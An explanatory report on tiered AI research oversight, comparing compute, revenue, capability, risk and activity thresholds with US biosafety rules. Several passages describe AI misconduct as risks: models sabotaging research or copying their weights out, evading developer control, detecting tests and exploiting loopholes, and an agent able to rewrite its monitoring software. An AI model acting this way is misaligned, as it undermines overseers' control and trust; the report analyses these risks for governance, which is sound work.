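# Tiered oversight of AI research: self-governance and independent audits for moderate-risk work, stricter rules for high-risk work

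## What does it mean to govern AI research by tiers of risk?

Tiered oversight of AI research is an approach to regulation in which a developer's duties grow with the risk of its proposed work. The simplest version has three tiers. A developer can do low-risk work without special supervision. It does moderate-risk work under its own rules, and outside auditors later check whether it followed them. It needs permission from someone outside the company before it can begin high-risk work.

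A tier is a class of work that carries a similar level of risk and falls under the same oversight rules. Moderate-risk work could do serious harm, but whoever drew up the tiers judges it safe enough for the developer to proceed without asking permission. High-risk work could do harm so large, or so hard to undo, that the developer's own judgement is not enough. "Moderate-risk AI research" is not an established legal category, so its meaning depends on whose classification is being used.

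Proposals to regulate AI by tiers of risk often classify finished products. A proposal on the website of Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center (2026) would create a US agency for AI with three levels of control: transparency rules for low-risk systems, audits and human oversight for higher-impact ones, and review by an interdisciplinary board before anyone deploys the most consequential ones. The agency would not regulate development. A scheme for research has to cover earlier work, which a company does on its own computers, often before it has anything to sell.

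### What the research consists of

The most expensive activity is usually the training run, in which a large cluster of computers adjusts a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers also experiment on trained models by fine-tuning them (training them further on narrower data), connecting them to tools, or removing the refusals that stop a public chatbot from answering dangerous requests. Some of these experiments are safety measures, because a developer has to try to make a model help design a weapon or break into a network to learn whether it could.

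Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from development because the system is already doing useful work, though only for the company that built it. They describe how the internal version of a model can differ from the public one. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The company may also let the model read proprietary code, edit experimental code and launch training runs, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers.

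The internal use that matters most for oversight is AI research done by AI systems. A model can design experiments, analyse the results and write code for its successor. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that the company's model Claude has a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and they note that Sam Altman of OpenAI has set March 2028 as the target for a fully automated AI researcher. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and think some may never be released. They reason that AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive workers these companies employ, so a company that automates their work pulls further ahead and may then prefer to keep the system away from competitors. Outsiders have little information with which to test this forecast.

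### How harm can come before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, explains why testing a powerful AI model just before release is too late to address some risks. Crash-testing cars before sale makes sense because a car mostly endangers people who drive it or meet it on the road, but an AI model can cause harm before it is released. A thief can steal its weights, and an employee can misuse it while only employees have access. A model that pursues goals its makers did not intend could also sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines while the company is still training it or using it internally.

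METR also argues that a company can end the danger from offering a model publicly or using it internally by stopping that use. Once the model is trained, however, someone may steal the weights even if the company does no further work. The essay's argument rests on how the technology works and includes no estimate of how likely any of these events is.

Kwon and Casper are concerned that outsiders can't easily see how a company uses AI internally. Internal use generates none of the user reports, press coverage or scrutiny from rivals and independent researchers that a public product does, so officials learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The company's private decisions also shape its later products, since the internal system helps to build them.

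### Checking afterwards and asking beforehand

A tiered scheme mainly separates work that outsiders check after it has begun from work that cannot begin without their approval. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) drew the same contrast between penalties that an authority imposes after a breach and a licence that a developer must hold in advance.

Under a system of later checks, a developer can start work without approval, and an outsider has to discover what went wrong. If the rules require prior permission instead, the developer has to produce evidence and wait for approval before starting. Later checks take place after the work starts, which can still be long before any release. They work by deterrence and correction, and they suit harm that somebody can notice and repair. They do little about harm that is complete by the time the auditor arrives.

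Suppose a company wants an AI agent to speed up its research. In the mildest version, it gives a small, old model a copy of some training code on a machine with no internet connection and asks for suggestions. Engineers choose which suggestions to use and type them in themselves. Because this work is low-risk, the team can start whenever it likes without notifying anyone.

Now suppose the company uses a helpful-only version of its newest model and lets it edit experimental code and start small training runs. If this is moderate-risk work, the company follows its published safety framework, which lists the capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. It tests the agent for those capabilities, limits its permissions, logs its actions and has a manager sign off. The agent starts work the same day. Some weeks later, an auditor reads the logs, interviews the engineers,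 repeats a few of the tests and reports whether the company did what its framework promised. If the logging failed for two weeks, the auditor can report the gap, but nobody can recover the missing records.

In the high-risk version, the agent would run the training of the company's next flagship model and could rewrite the software that monitors it. The company submits evidence that it can keep control to an outside authority and waits for a decision. The authority may refuse, ask for more tests or attach conditions, such as a cap on the computing power the agent can use. The company must apply again to go beyond those conditions.

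A cautious rule-maker might well put the agent with editing rights in the high-risk tier too. A project's tier may also change while the work is underway. If a routine test showed that this agent had become good at breaking into computer systems, the company would have to stop and seek permission to continue.

### What evaluations, audits, inspections and licences can establish

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into networks like it. Anderljung and colleagues considered exhaustive testing nearly impossible because a general-purpose model might perform so many different tasks, and they pointed out that users keep finding ways to get more out of models after release. For example, asking a language model to reason step by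 step turned out to improve its answers. Models can also behave differently in tests than in use.

In an independent audit, an outsider uses non-public evidence to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide the auditor's work into evaluation and verification. Evaluation, as they use the term, includes measuring the organisation as well as its models. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit can therefore establish whether the company followed its own procedures, which no test of a model can do.

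But an audit needs a meaningful standard to check against. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to the system can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks. An audit's ability to rule out deception, as opposed to honest error, depends on the auditor's access, which they grade in assurance levels. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list more basic obstacles: opaque models, inconsistent documentation and a lack of standard audit tools and metrics. A private auditor also has no power of its own to stop the work.

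Government inspection is examination by officials who can legally demand entry and documents, which auditors have to negotiate for. Kwon and Casper note that inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site at American nuclear plants, with live access to monitoring data. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the government examine every covered AI developer from the outset. Officials would check whether the developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough, which an audit against the company's own framework doesn't establish. Accredited private verifiers might later add to this work, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Inspectors also need to know which companies to examine. Kwon and Casper found that a US federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let regulators request code, data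 and weights, but that regulators would have no sign of which companies to ask when systems are purely internal.

*The AI regulator's toolbox* describes a regime in which organisations must obtain a licence, or official permission, before they train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that trigger extra duties. A licence shows that an authority looked at the evidence on a given date and found its conditions met. Licensing gives the authority the power to refuse permission, but it adds no knowledge about the model, and a licence can be no better than the evaluations and inspections behind it.

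### Early proposals, 2023 and 2024

Anderljung and some two dozen co-authors, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published their paper in July 2023. They called industry self-regulation an important first step that would probably not be enough. They argued that governments should help to create safety standards, require developers to register and report, and acquire the means to enforce the standards. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate, and they thought that requiring licences for the models of the day could be excessive. They also argued that licensing only deployment might come too late, because companies often use new models internally or show them to paid testers first, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

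In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how to hold AI developers and users to account. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations; NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) records that industry supplied nearly half of those. The resulting *AI Accountability Policy Report* (NTIA, 2024) describes accountability as a chain in which disclosure and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as regulation or legal liability. The full text, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), describes independent evaluation as a way to verify developers' material claims and to measure high-risk systems against criteria for trustworthy AI.

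NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), the report's chapter on tiers, endorsed them and distinguished those based on a system's potential to affect safety or rights from those based on its capabilities. It cited one commenter's "baseline plus" idea, in which every system meets a common minimum and riskier ones meet additional requirements. It recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems as needed, in some cases before release and again during use. These recommendations to government had no legal force. NTIA also wanted risk assessments to fit the setting in which people use a system, which is hard to apply to an experiment that has no users yet.

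### Why not treat all research alike?

Expertise is scarce, and an authority that had to approve every experiment would spend most of its specialists' time on harmless ones. Anderljung and colleagues worry that a regulator without enough specialists would come to depend on the companies it supervises, and Brundage and colleagues observe that audits cost more the more confidence they provide.

Delaying research also does harm, including to safety. Work on making models reliable is itself AI research, so a rule that slows all AI research could worsen the problems it is meant to solve, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. They also feared that heavy compliance costs would entrench the largest companies.

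These considerations alone might favour leaving all oversight to the developers. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation came close to that position in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), her response to the NTIA report. She wanted American firms to hire more engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers", and preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster.

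Her point about adaptability is fair, but it does not address who bears the risk. If someone steals a dangerous model, most victims will have had no dealings with the company that trained it. The company meanwhile gains from moving quickly. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a model early to meet a deadline. A voluntary framework leaves the decision with the people under that pressure.

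Developers also know far more than regulators about what they are building. This is a reason to let them manage routine risks, since they can see problems sooner and fix them faster. But it also means that developers will often classify their own projects, and they have an obvious interest in choosing a lower tier. Unless outsiders can check the classification as well as the work, a company could avoid having to get permission by calling a high-risk project moderate.

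### What if nobody knows the risk in advance?

The first objection to any such scheme is that it assigns duties by risk before anyone has done the work that would reveal the risk. Anderljung and colleagues identified unexpected capabilities as one of three central problems. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly as models grew. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but developers can fail to foresee gradual improvements too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found no stable scientific consensus to build on. It reported that methods for anticipating misuse remained immature and that most organisations did not systematically list the ways people might misuse their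 systems.

Proposals usually call for developers to assign risk tiers more than once. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends that they assess risk and assign a tier before training, when they can only estimate what the model will be able to do, and keep doing so after deployment. METR similarly wants developers to forecast capabilities and to test for dangerous ones before staff begin using a model widely.

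Repeated sorting answers much of the objection, and it works when a warning sign appears before the harm and someone is looking at that moment. This is harder with internal systems because, as Kwon and Casper point out, companies can modify them continuously, without the release dates that would otherwise prompt a new assessment. Repeated sorting also cannot undo a training run that has already produced a dangerous model. To prevent that kind of harm, a scheme has to place work in the stricter tier on suspicion, before anyone can prove that it belongs there. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this when they advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be capable enough to need regulating.

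## Where should the line between moderate and high risk sit?

A scheme that places work in the stricter tier on suspicion needs a written definition of what counts as grounds for suspicion. Legislators, companies and researchers have used or proposed five kinds of test, based on the computing power that goes into a model, the size of the company, the abilities of the model, the estimated risk of the work, and the type of activity. They wrote most of these tests to decide which companies must publish safety documents or which models need extra safeguards. Deciding which research needs outside permission is harder, because the decision has to be made before the work starts.

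### The legal definition of catastrophic risk

US state law comes closest to officially defining how much harm is too much. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to enact a law on frontier developers, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it extends to research inside the company.

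The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. It might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the definition virtually identical to those in California and New York (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

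This definition sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths is "material". The single-incident condition also excludes cumulative harm, such as a million small frauds that together cost more than $1 billion. Compute and revenue determine which companies the laws cover, and the definition is used only to determine which risks those companies' safety frameworks have to address.

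### Training compute

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk", the Act's term for the class of general-purpose models that face its strictest requirements (European Commission, *Article 51*, as of 27 July 2026).

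Compute is an attractive measure because a developer knows the figure before training starts. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, cites the AI Act's reasoning that developers have to plan training and allocate computing power in advance. California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires state officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether a developer can apply a test before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on these criteria. A large run leaves traces in chip purchases, electricity use and cloud companies' records, although no cloud company will have records of a run if the developer uses its own data centres.

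Training compute is a much weaker guide to danger. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, draws on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos to list four ways of building a highly capable model below a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or, with no extra training, spend more computing power when the model answers questions. Ansari suggests, using illustrative figures rather than measurements, that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length.

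Developers can also distill a large model by using its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to an article on JD Supra, New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. California's law has no such clause. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes New York's amended definition using only the 10^26 test.

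Further training is another gap, because most fine-tuning falls far below the EU's compute threshold for modified models. Under EU guidelines, which the law firm WilmerHale summarises in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties once the modification uses one-third of the original training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%.

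Meanwhile, training keeps getting more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years. A compute threshold would have to fall just as fast to keep covering that ability.

By contrast, France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10^25, and the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*.

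The disagreement comes from different views of the line's purpose. A line that marks a fixed level of danger has to come down as training becomes more efficient, while one that marks the few most advanced models has to go up as companies train bigger ones. California chose to mark the most advanced models, and its legislators conceded in the text of the law that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. A fixed level of danger seems the better basis for a permission requirement, since a dangerous model does not become safer when a rival trains a better one. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds remain useful as a first screen but can't govern what happens after training.

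### Company size

The state laws apply their heavier duties only to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that passes the compute test and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York originally based this second threshold on spending on compute and switched to revenue when it amended its law.

Accountants and tax authorities can check revenue without knowing anything about AI. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a company to stay below the line by splitting itself up. But a start-up that has raised $5 billion may have no revenue, and year-old accounts can understate a fast-growing company's revenue.

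Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a piece of research is. A small company may even be a riskier place to keep a dangerous model, if it has fewer people guarding the weights. Revenue is, however, a reasonable guide to who can afford lawyers, auditors and a compliance department, and California's law uses the term "well-resourced" developers.

### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds measure danger more directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open up new ones. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones.

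The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks of this kind in 2025, most of them under no legal obligation. The frameworks differ a good deal, so a model that needs extra safeguards at one company might not need them at another. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the various approaches to risk management divergent and sometimes incompatible, which makes it hard to compare risk across developers. State law doesn't remove these differences, because it requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are.

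Only someone with access to the model, usually the developer, can verify the result. A company that wants a low score can get one without lying by testing an early version, giving the model few tools, or stopping after a handful of attempts. It can also define a threshold in words such as "significant help" and decide later what they mean.

Capability tests can miss an ability even when they are run honestly. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Caputo and colleagues add that the tests may miss a model that is weak at most tasks but very good at one dangerous one. Companies have partly adapted to this. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards, without waiting for proof of danger, because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

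Tests also become too easy for the most capable models. A model with a time horizon of 8 hours, as METR measures it, completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 8 hours. In its May 2026 update to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly every task in the set, the test can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. A regulator could therefore use this test to enforce a line at 8 hours but not one at 40. Harder tasks would help for a while, but someone has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes a person.

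The biggest drawback of a permission scheme is timing, because before training, a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

### Estimated risk

Caputo and colleagues want to sort systems by the harm they are likely to cause, which depends only partly on their capabilities. Their memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They take nuclear safety and aviation as models, where risk managers estimate the probability and severity of each harm and decide which combinations to accept. In their example, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one might not be.

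To make such an estimate, an analyst traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm. For a cyberattack, the analyst might consider how likely someone is to steal the model's weights or get past its refusals, what that person could then do, and how well the targets defend themselves. Two models with the same abilities can therefore belong in different tiers. A model's tier can also change while the model stays the same, for instance when someone discovers a new way to get past its refusals (a jailbreak).

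The participants thought cybersecurity was the most promising place to start quantifying risk. It has established methods and incident reports, and minor attacks will probably provide data before major ones occur. Loss of control over a model is much harder to quantify. Where risk can't be quantified, the memo recommends basing tiers on detailed scenarios, and using capability thresholds only where scenarios don't work either.

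Outsiders can check the reasoning behind a risk estimate, but if the event has never happened, they can't check the estimate against experience. This gives a developer plenty of room to lower the estimate. Halving three probabilities in a chain of steps cuts the final figure to an eighth, and each change might look defensible. To allow for measurement error, the memo proposes a safety buffer that puts borderline systems in the higher tier. The buffer grows with the uncertainty and with the seriousness of the tier. That helps with error, but a developer that chooses its own assumptions can also understate its uncertainty, which shrinks the buffer.

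### Type of activity

Rule-makers could instead list the kinds of work that need permission, such as training a new frontier model, removing a model's refusals, or letting an AI system change the software that monitors it. Biologists already classify some laboratory work partly by what researchers intend to do.

A list of high-risk activities can be applied before any model exists, and it can cover internal deployment. Inspectors can compare a project's description with its computing jobs, access permissions and logs. Developers can most easily evade the list by describing the work differently or dividing it into pieces that each look routine. Lists also go out of date, and they treat an activity the same way whether the model is weak or dangerous.

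### Four imaginary projects

Four hypothetical projects show how much a project's risk classification depends on the test used. Suppose the possible tests for high risk are whether a project exceeds the legal thresholds for compute or revenue, crosses a capability threshold like OpenAI's Critical, has at least a 1% chance of causing a billion-dollar disaster, or involves one of the three activities listed above.

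- A large company with $10 billion in revenue trains a new frontier model with 2×10^26 FLOP. The model crosses no capability threshold, the company guards it well, and analysts put the chance of disaster at 0.5%.
- A small company with $40 million in revenue trains a new frontier model with 5×10^25 FLOP. Better methods give it about the same abilities, but weaker security raises the estimate to 2%.
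- A company with $200 million in revenue takes another developer's model, the product of 8×10^25 FLOP, and trains it further with 10^24. The model becomes far better at breaking into computer networks and crosses the capability threshold. The estimate is 3%.
- A university with an income of $1 billion studies an open model, one whose weights anybody can download, by removing its refusals. The model crosses no threshold, and the study adds almost nothing to the risk.

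| Project | Compute (US) | Compute (EU) | Revenue | Capability | Estimated risk | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's training run | High | High | High | Not high | Not high | High |
| Small company's training run | Not high | High | Not high | Not high | High | High |
| Further training for cyber ability | Not high | Not high | Not high | High | High | Not high |
| University study | Not high | Not high | High | Not high | Not high | High |

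No two columns match. The state laws' heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue, so they would apply only to the large company. The university meets the revenue threshold but falls far below the compute threshold. New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research, while California does not.

The small company's run uses a quarter of the compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that gap closes in about 15 months. If it improves 60-fold a year, the gap closes in four months.

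The cyber project is the most worrying of the four, but both compute tests miss it. Its original and further training total 8.1×10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. Under the EU test, the company doesn't become the provider of a new model, because its further training used little more than 1% of the compute of the original. The activity list also misses the project because it doesn't include further training, and adding all further training would bring in a large share of ordinary AI research. Yet the list covers the university's work, the safest of the four, because it makes no exception for models that are already public.

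Combining the tests is also difficult, because all four projects would need permission if one "high" were enough, and none would if every test had to agree. It would be better to use compute and activity to decide which projects to review early, and capability and estimated risk to decide their tier. Article 51 already works partly this way. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to qualify for stricter rules, but a model can also qualify because of its abilities, and the European Commission can designate one that is below the threshold.

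### When is the stricter tier worth its cost?

A simple break-even rule can help with borderline cases. The stricter tier is worth using when

(probability of harm under moderate oversight − probability under strict oversight) × size of the harm > added cost of strict oversight.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cyber project has a 3% chance of causing $1 billion in harm under moderate oversight, and that the conditions attached to a permit would reduce this to 1%. Strict oversight would then reduce expected harm by $20 million (0.02 × $1 billion). The project belongs in the stricter tier if the added fees, staff time, delay and lost benefits come to less than that.

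The rule depends on how much the stricter tier reduces the risk. Requiring a permit for a very dangerous project would not make it safer if the project then went ahead unchanged. An authority can also refuse the permit, which removes most of the risk along with all of the project's benefits. The calculation should include those benefits, but Caputo and colleagues consider them even harder to measure than the risks.

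Estimates can easily be too uncertain to show whether strict oversight is worth its cost. Suppose experts think it would reduce the probability by between 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points. The justified cost then ranges from $1 million to $25 million, so a process costing $15 million could be worth far less than its cost or much more. Averaging the estimates gives a single figure, but it is only as reliable as the guesses used to produce it.

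Irreversible harm is a further reason to wait. Suppose a project worth $40 million is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 6% chance of a $1 billion disaster. The average risk is 3%, or $30 million in expected harm, so starting at once is worth $10 million on balance. If a $5 million test would reveal which kind of project it is, the developer could test first and go ahead only if the project were harmless. That would be worth $20 million on average, or $15 million after paying for the test, so testing first is better even though the project looked worthwhile without it. A developer that could notice and reverse the harm could instead start at once and learn along the way.

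The rule is even harder to apply to very large harms. For a $1 trillion disaster, reducing the probability by one in ten thousand would justify spending $100 million, but no existing test could detect a change that small, so whoever picks the probability in effect picks the tier. Averages also work best for losses that recur and that an insurer can spread across many cases, and are a poor guide to a loss from which a society might not recover.

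### Who should classify the work?

The result of the break-even rule depends on who applies it. If the developer of the cyber project expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own break-even cost would be $2 million, and it would sincerely consider a $15 million permit process excessive.

Developers currently do most of the sorting. Under the state laws, they choose their own capability thresholds and assess their own models against them. EU officials have more control. Pinsent Masons explains that a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it has done so, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Still, Carey, a critic whom Ansari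 cites, objects that the Act leaves private companies to define much of what systemic risk means.

The developers' claim to this role rests on their expertise. Caputo and colleagues accept it, but they expect companies to be most tempted to cut corners with the most capable systems. They add that auditors and government mandates would make corner-cutting less likely but wouldn't eliminate it, and that companies might also capture the auditors and regulators. The experts at the Oxford meeting didn't settle on an exact division of labour, but they agreed the current one was probably not the best.

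Part of the dispute comes from treating two decisions as one. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and the memo reserves it for governments and public deliberation. Deciding which side of the line a particular project falls on is more technical, and developers have a stronger claim to take part in it. But they lack some of the evidence needed to estimate misuse. Governments are better placed to know which hostile groups exist and what they can do.

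The most workable division of responsibility would have public authorities draw the line, developers propose a tier for each project, and an outside reviewer decide whether to move the project up. The reviewer would also have to sample projects that developers labelled moderate, because otherwise nobody might ever review the cyber project.

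## How do biology and aviation divide oversight by risk?

In American biology and aviation, public authorities have long set the rules and left many of the decisions to the people they oversee. Research institutions run committees that approve most genetic engineering experiments, and federal officials keep a small number of decisions for themselves. Aircraft manufacturers' own employees certify much of the design of their aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

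### The NIH Guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, first issued rules for recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different sources) nearly 50 years ago. The current NIH Guidelines date from April 2024 and sort experiments into six categories. Each research institution appoints an institutional biosafety committee, which makes most of the decisions.

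| Example | Who has to approve | When work can start |
|---|---|---|
| Using an exact copy of a DNA sequence that exists in nature | Nobody (exempt) | At once, without registration |
| Combining genes from harmless microbes, where no exemption applies | The committee | As soon as the scientist files a registration; the committee reviews it afterwards |
| Adding genes to a virus that causes serious human disease | The committee | After approval |
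| Putting engineered genes into a human volunteer | The committee, plus any other regulators | After all approvals |
| Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin, such as botulinum | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee | After both approvals |
| Giving a microbe drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | NIH's director and the committee | After at least 15 days of public comment and both approvals |

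The committee's approval is internal, because the institution appoints the committee and most of its members usually work there. Biology therefore has a large middle category of research that scientists can start only after their own institution approves it. A tiered scheme for AI could similarly require a company's internal safety board to approve some projects before they start, without involving the government.

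Biologists can sort work by risk because they usually know what they are starting with. They assign disease-causing agents to four risk groups, by how ill they make people and whether treatments exist, and match the work to one of four biosafety levels, which specify laboratory features and working practices. A scientist who wants to engineer a virus from Risk Group 3 will usually need a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory. A committee can check the virus, the inserted genes and the laboratory before the work begins.

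The Guidelines put experiments that fit none of the descriptions in the category where work can start on notification, so an unforeseen experiment gets fairly light treatment. NIH concedes in the text that it cannot foresee every experiment and that the Guidelines will never be complete, but it has added rules as techniques appeared. Amendments that took effect in September 2024 clarified the minimum containment for organisms with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population faster than normal inheritance would (NIH, 2024).

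NIH now wants to replace the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy and invites responses until 19 October 2026. The existing rules stay in force until NIH finishes the new policy. The draft would cover natural pathogens as well as engineered organisms. All research it covers would need approval before it starts, so researchers could no longer begin work just by giving notice. A single committee member could approve low-risk work, and anything the draft does not assign elsewhere would go to the full committee.

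Under the draft, federal approval would depend partly on how much is known about an agent. An institution would need NIH's approval before working with a new or emerging agent that has no established risk group or recommended containment level. NIH would also give up some routine decisions. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), committees currently need its approval to lower the containment level for any project. The draft would let them do so themselves for Risk Group 2 agents, and for more dangerous agents once NIH had approved the same work at the lower level.

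The draft would also require institutions to publish incident reports and to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours. Institutions could report near-misses confidentially to a new national data centre, and NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement unless an infection or an environmental release occurred. The Guidelines' long use shows that scientists can work under such a system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. The plan for a data centre suggests that nobody has had good figures.

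### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Separate federal policies cover experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. In 2024 the government replaced its 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies with a single one, *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*, which had two categories. Category 1 covered research with dangerous agents whose results someone could misuse, and institutions and the agencies funding them mainly oversaw it. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and required review by a federal department.

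Researchers had to classify their own proposals. Virginia Tech told its scientists that a project was potentially Category 2 if it used an agent on one list and they could reasonably anticipate an outcome on a second list. Experts can easily disagree about what is reasonable to anticipate. Critics complained that reviewers might lack expertise in the relevant field and that the rules did not cover laboratories without federal funding.

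Institutions never applied the policy in full. They had prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May. The order suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to revise or replace the policy. NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 rules. By 9 May no other agency had told institutions how it would carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

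The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than 14 months and prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition. The definition covers work on any biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more transmissible, helping it infect new hosts and reviving an extinct pathogen. The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or with foreign institutions or individuals of concern.

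A second category covers work that could lead to one of those outcomes. A single national body must review each such project and should normally make its recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days. The reviewers mainly decide whether the project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. Its safety plan has to show how the scientists will avoid doing such research, since no safeguards would make it eligible for funding.

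Institutions still do much of the oversight themselves. The lead scientist assesses each proposal and attests in writing whether it falls under the definitions, and an official at the institution certifies the application. If the project might fall under them, a panel of at least five people with relevant expertise helps analyse its risks and benefits. The panel later checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the safety plan. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its funding for up to five years if the rules are broken.

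Each year, the national body may also audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations, the statements that a project is not dangerous. This is close to the sampling that would catch AI developers who label a high-risk project as moderate-risk. If the body audited a full quarter at random and recognised every false statement it saw, a single false statement would have a 75% chance of going undetected, but an institution that made four would get all of them through only about 32% of the time (0.75^4). The policy sets no minimum, so the actual chance of an audit could be far lower.

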